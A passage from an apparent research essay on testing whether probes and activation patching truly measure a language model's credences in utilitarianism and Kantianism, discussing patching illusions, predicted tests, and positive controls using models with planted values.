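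Suppose the network runs on 1 and we patch in part of its state from a run on 5. The two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the first state the second state's projection on v. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. The patch produces this output without changing h₃. It moves half of the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, into h₂, which is normally 0. Patching the first two entries in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1, so the result of patching along v does not show that the network stores its input there.

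Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small when it had to name the person John gives a bottle of milk to. They trained a direction in one MLP layer's activations so that patching along it would make the model favour the wrong name. This patch removed 46.7% of the right name's lead, while patching the layer's entire activation slightly increased the lead. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the model, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

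Researchers dispute whether this is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that, in the tiny network, rotating the coordinates would make v the faithful direction. They think real models leave less room for such a rotation, because it would have to mix activations from separate components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole. When researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the tiny network, patching along v raises the output by 4 and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, so patching both leaves it unchanged. A training method that rewards larger effects will favor directions like v, whether or not they isolate a concept. In Qwen2.5-0.5B,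 patching along one direction trained this way moved the judgment of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the whole input's effect removed most of the excess.

Researchers who report a credence direction should also report the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. If the direction shifts verdicts by 30 percentage points and the whole state shifts them by 2, the method probably produced most of the 30-point shift. The whole-state patch must cover enough tokens, though. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only one of two altered words in an early layer, the answer moved about half as far as when they patched the whole layer, because the other word still affected the answer.

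*Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Removing one direction may leave the same information along another. If the verdicts survive the removal, researchers should train a new probe on the edited states before concluding that the model does not use the credence.

### Two dilemmas and four predictions

All the tests so far would suit a direction for sentiment or grammar equally well. A credence in a moral theory should also respond to some changes and not to others:

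| Change | A credence in utilitarianism should | Result against the reading |
|---|---|---|
| A different dilemma | Stay the same while verdicts vary | The reading follows the verdict |
| Higher stakes, same dilemma | Stay the same | The reading rises with the number of lives |
| A rise in credence in a rival theory | Fall | Both readings rise |
| A good argument for utilitarianism | Rise | The reading doesn't move, or moves as much when a text merely describes the theory |

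An agent whose credences are known helps show how a credence differs from confidence in a verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained such agents to act in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. They set the credences in advance, and under one of the rules they consider, the agent weights each theory's score by its credence in that theory.

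Setting the scale problem aside, suppose that a language model follows the same rule, with a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in Kant's ban on lying. The householder is hiding five people from the man with the sword in dilemma A and one in dilemma B. For the utilitarian, a successful lie is worth 1 unit per person saved. For the Kantian, any lie is 5 units worse than the truth, however many people it saves. Suppose also that the model's confidence that the lie is acceptable is σ of the lie's expected advantage.

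| Case | Expected advantage of lying | Verdict-confidence measure | Credence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, five people | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| B, one person | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| A, after a good argument for Kant | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| B, after the same argument | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

A probe that reads 0.88 in dilemma A and 0.31 in dilemma B has found the model's confidence that it should lie. Researchers who tested only dilemma A might mistake the 0.88 for a high credence in utilitarianism. Different credences can also produce the same verdict confidence. If a model has a credence of 0.5 in each theory and is hiding nine people, the advantage of lying is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.0, which again gives a confidence of 0.88.

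The probe must read 0.7 in both A and B, but a broken probe that outputs 0.7 for every text would also pass that test. The last two rows are needed to rule out such a probe. The reading must be the same in both dilemmas, and must change by the same amount in both when the model has a reason to change its credence.

Before using a pair of dilemmas, researchers should also check that the model answers them differently. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a voting rule under which raising the stakes for one theory need not give it more influence. A model that decided this way might be equally confident in A and B, and the pair would not distinguish the two measures.

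The argument test is the hardest of the four to run well. A reasonable design would put one of three texts of equal length before an unrelated dilemma: a new argument for utilitarianism, the same argument with an obvious flaw, or a neutral summary of the theory. If the reading rises after all three, it tracks the topic. If it rises equally after the sound and the flawed argument, the model may just be deferring to whatever the prompt asserts. Presenting the argument as one that the user rejects would help rule out sycophancy. A reading that does not change is harder to interpret. The argument may have appeared many times in the training data, in which case it gives the model no new information, and nobody can say exactly how much a moral argument should change a reasonable reader's credence.

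To test whether credence in one theory falls as credence in a rival rises, researchers need a separate reading for each theory, because a softmax function would force the readings to sum to 1. If separate readings of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.2 after an argument, the fall in the second is evidence of a trade-off. If they become 0.8 and 0.5, they sum to more than 1, which credences in rival theories can't do.

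### Models with planted values

A probe might fail these tests because it measures poorly or because the model has no credences. A positive control helps to separate the two explanations. Researchers train copies of a model to choose between acts by a known weighting, such as 0.7 for welfare and 0.3 for duty, without stating the numbers. Other copies get 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8. A colleague who doesn't know which copy is which then applies the probe. If the readings follow the planted weights on new dilemmas, the probe can at least detect a weighting. If they bear no relation to the weights, a reading of 0.7 in an ordinary model is very weak evidence of a credence.

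Several recent studies have planted values or beliefs in language models, though the four compared here did not plant a credence in a moral theory. The closest is by Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a utility function from economics:

u = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if everyone acted the same way)

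The weight κ measures concern for Kant's question of what would happen if everyone did the same. One copy of the model was trained with κ = 0.5 and another with κ = 0, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma. The copies' choices in three kinds of game were then used to estimate κ.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, planted two levels of risk aversion in Llama-3.1-8B and estimated them from the scores the model gave to the answers A and B. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a flat. They compared those weights with the weights implied by the model's later choices, and then had the model report the attribute weights.

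Only Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to use hidden states to recover the traits they had trained into their models. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military contexts. They made another 96 by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of one that already has the trait. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states.

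| Study | Planted | Evidence used | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | κ of 0.5 and 0 | Choices | 0.41 and 0.17 |
| Buchanan and Foster | Risk aversion of 0.0001 and 0.0045 | Scores for A and B | 0.000087 and 0.00456 |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Random attribute weights | Choices | Correlation of 0.84 with planted weights |
| Plunkett and colleagues | The same weights | Self-reports | Correlation of 0.54 with weights implied by choices |
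| Szablewski and colleagues | False beliefs, a preference or a fixation | Hidden states, read by an oracle | 41.1% accuracy, or 16.3% after distillation |

The 0.17 should have been 0 and is higher than the 0.05 that Lu and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o before training, which makes the 0.41 less convincing. One explanation they offer is that choices sometimes carry almost no information about κ. If an agent expects others to act as it does, the two payoffs in the formula are equal. When both are 40, u is 40 for every value of κ. The training may also have been too limited to instil the intended values. A positive control with a single planted value would not have revealed this problem. The training prompts for the Kantian copy also stated κ, so a probe might find a memorised number.

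Buchanan and Foster recovered their values much more precisely, but under favourable conditions. Their training pushed the scores for A and B directly towards the formula they later used for estimation. The weight on risk relative to return also had a fixed meaning because each option came with its expected return and standard deviation, whereas a dilemma about lying doesn't state the utilitarian and Kantian values of its options.

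The weights in the study by Plunkett and colleagues never appeared in the training data, and the model made its choices and its reports in separate conversations. Before this training, GPT-4o's reports correlated at only 0.10 with the trained model's weights, so common sense about flats can't explain the trained model's correlation of 0.54. Training the model to report other characters' weights raised the correlation to 0.74. The agreement between choices and reports is convergent evidence, and researchers could add a probe as a third method.

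The results from Szablewski and colleagues limit what any positive control can establish. They matched their models for how often the trait showed in behaviour, but the oracle's success depended heavily on how the trait had been trained in. For models distilled from teachers trained on pairs of better and worse answers, its accuracy was only 5.6%. The oracle could also compare each model's hidden states with those of the original model, which a credence probe usually could not do. A method that recovers a planted credence of 0.7 after one kind of training might miss a credence that a model acquired through ordinary training. Models with planted credences should therefore come from several training methods. They should also keep their general abilities, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues, because a damaged model is a poor guide to ordinary ones.

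Planting a weighting in a model also doesn't determine its credences, because of the scale problem. For example, model P has credences of 0.7 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in Kantianism, and puts both theories on the same scale. Model Q has a credence of 0.5 in each, but multiplies utilitarian scores by 1.4 and Kantian scores by 0.6. Both models weight the theories 0.7 to 0.3, so they give the same verdicts.

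One might hope that an argument would tell them apart. Suppose it doubles the odds in favour of Kant:

| Model | New credences | New weights | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 7 to 6 |
| Q | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.47 and 0.40 | 7 to 6 |

The two models still rank every pair of acts in the same order. Q's preferences are now about 13% weaker, but that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. A change in the verdicts can therefore show that a credence has moved without revealing its level. A method that read 0.7 in P and 0.5 in Q would provide information that verdicts alone can't. To build such a pair, researchers would have to instil the credences in another way, perhaps by training the models on different statements about how likely each theory is. They would then have to show that the method wasn't just detecting the memorised statements.

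### Whether people could pass

A defender of credence readings could reply that these standards are stricter than those for people. Economists infer people's credences from their bets, or from forecasts they are paid to make accurately, without first intervening on their brains. People explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires long before anyone could measure brain activity. Their moral judgments also shift with wording and mood, so many people would fail a strict paraphrase test.

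Requiring perfect stability would be too strict, since hardly anyone would then count as having credences. Researchers could set a fairer threshold by giving people the same reworded dilemmas and the same changes in stakes, then checking whether the model's readings are about as steady as the people's answers.

The objection is less convincing against the causal tests. An economist who infers a person's credence from bets makes no claim about where in the brain it is. A neuroscientist who claimed that activity in one brain region was a person's credence in utilitarianism would need controls, discriminant validity and evidence that the brain used that activity. The credence reading is like the neuroscientist's claim, so it needs the same kinds of evidence. Someone who defends only the behavioural claim can do without the probe and the patching, but must still explain why the attributed credence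 stays the same when the stakes change and shifts in response to arguments.

The evidence we usually rely on with people is also weaker when it comes from a model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people share an evolutionary and cultural history, which gives them much common ground in interpreting one another. We lack that common ground with a language model, and a model will argue as a utilitarian in one conversation and as a Kantian in the next if its users ask it to. Lu and colleagues compare their estimate of κ for the untrained GPT-4o with one of 0.10 for human subjects, but they rightly treat the model's figure as a summary of its choices with no direct psychological meaning.
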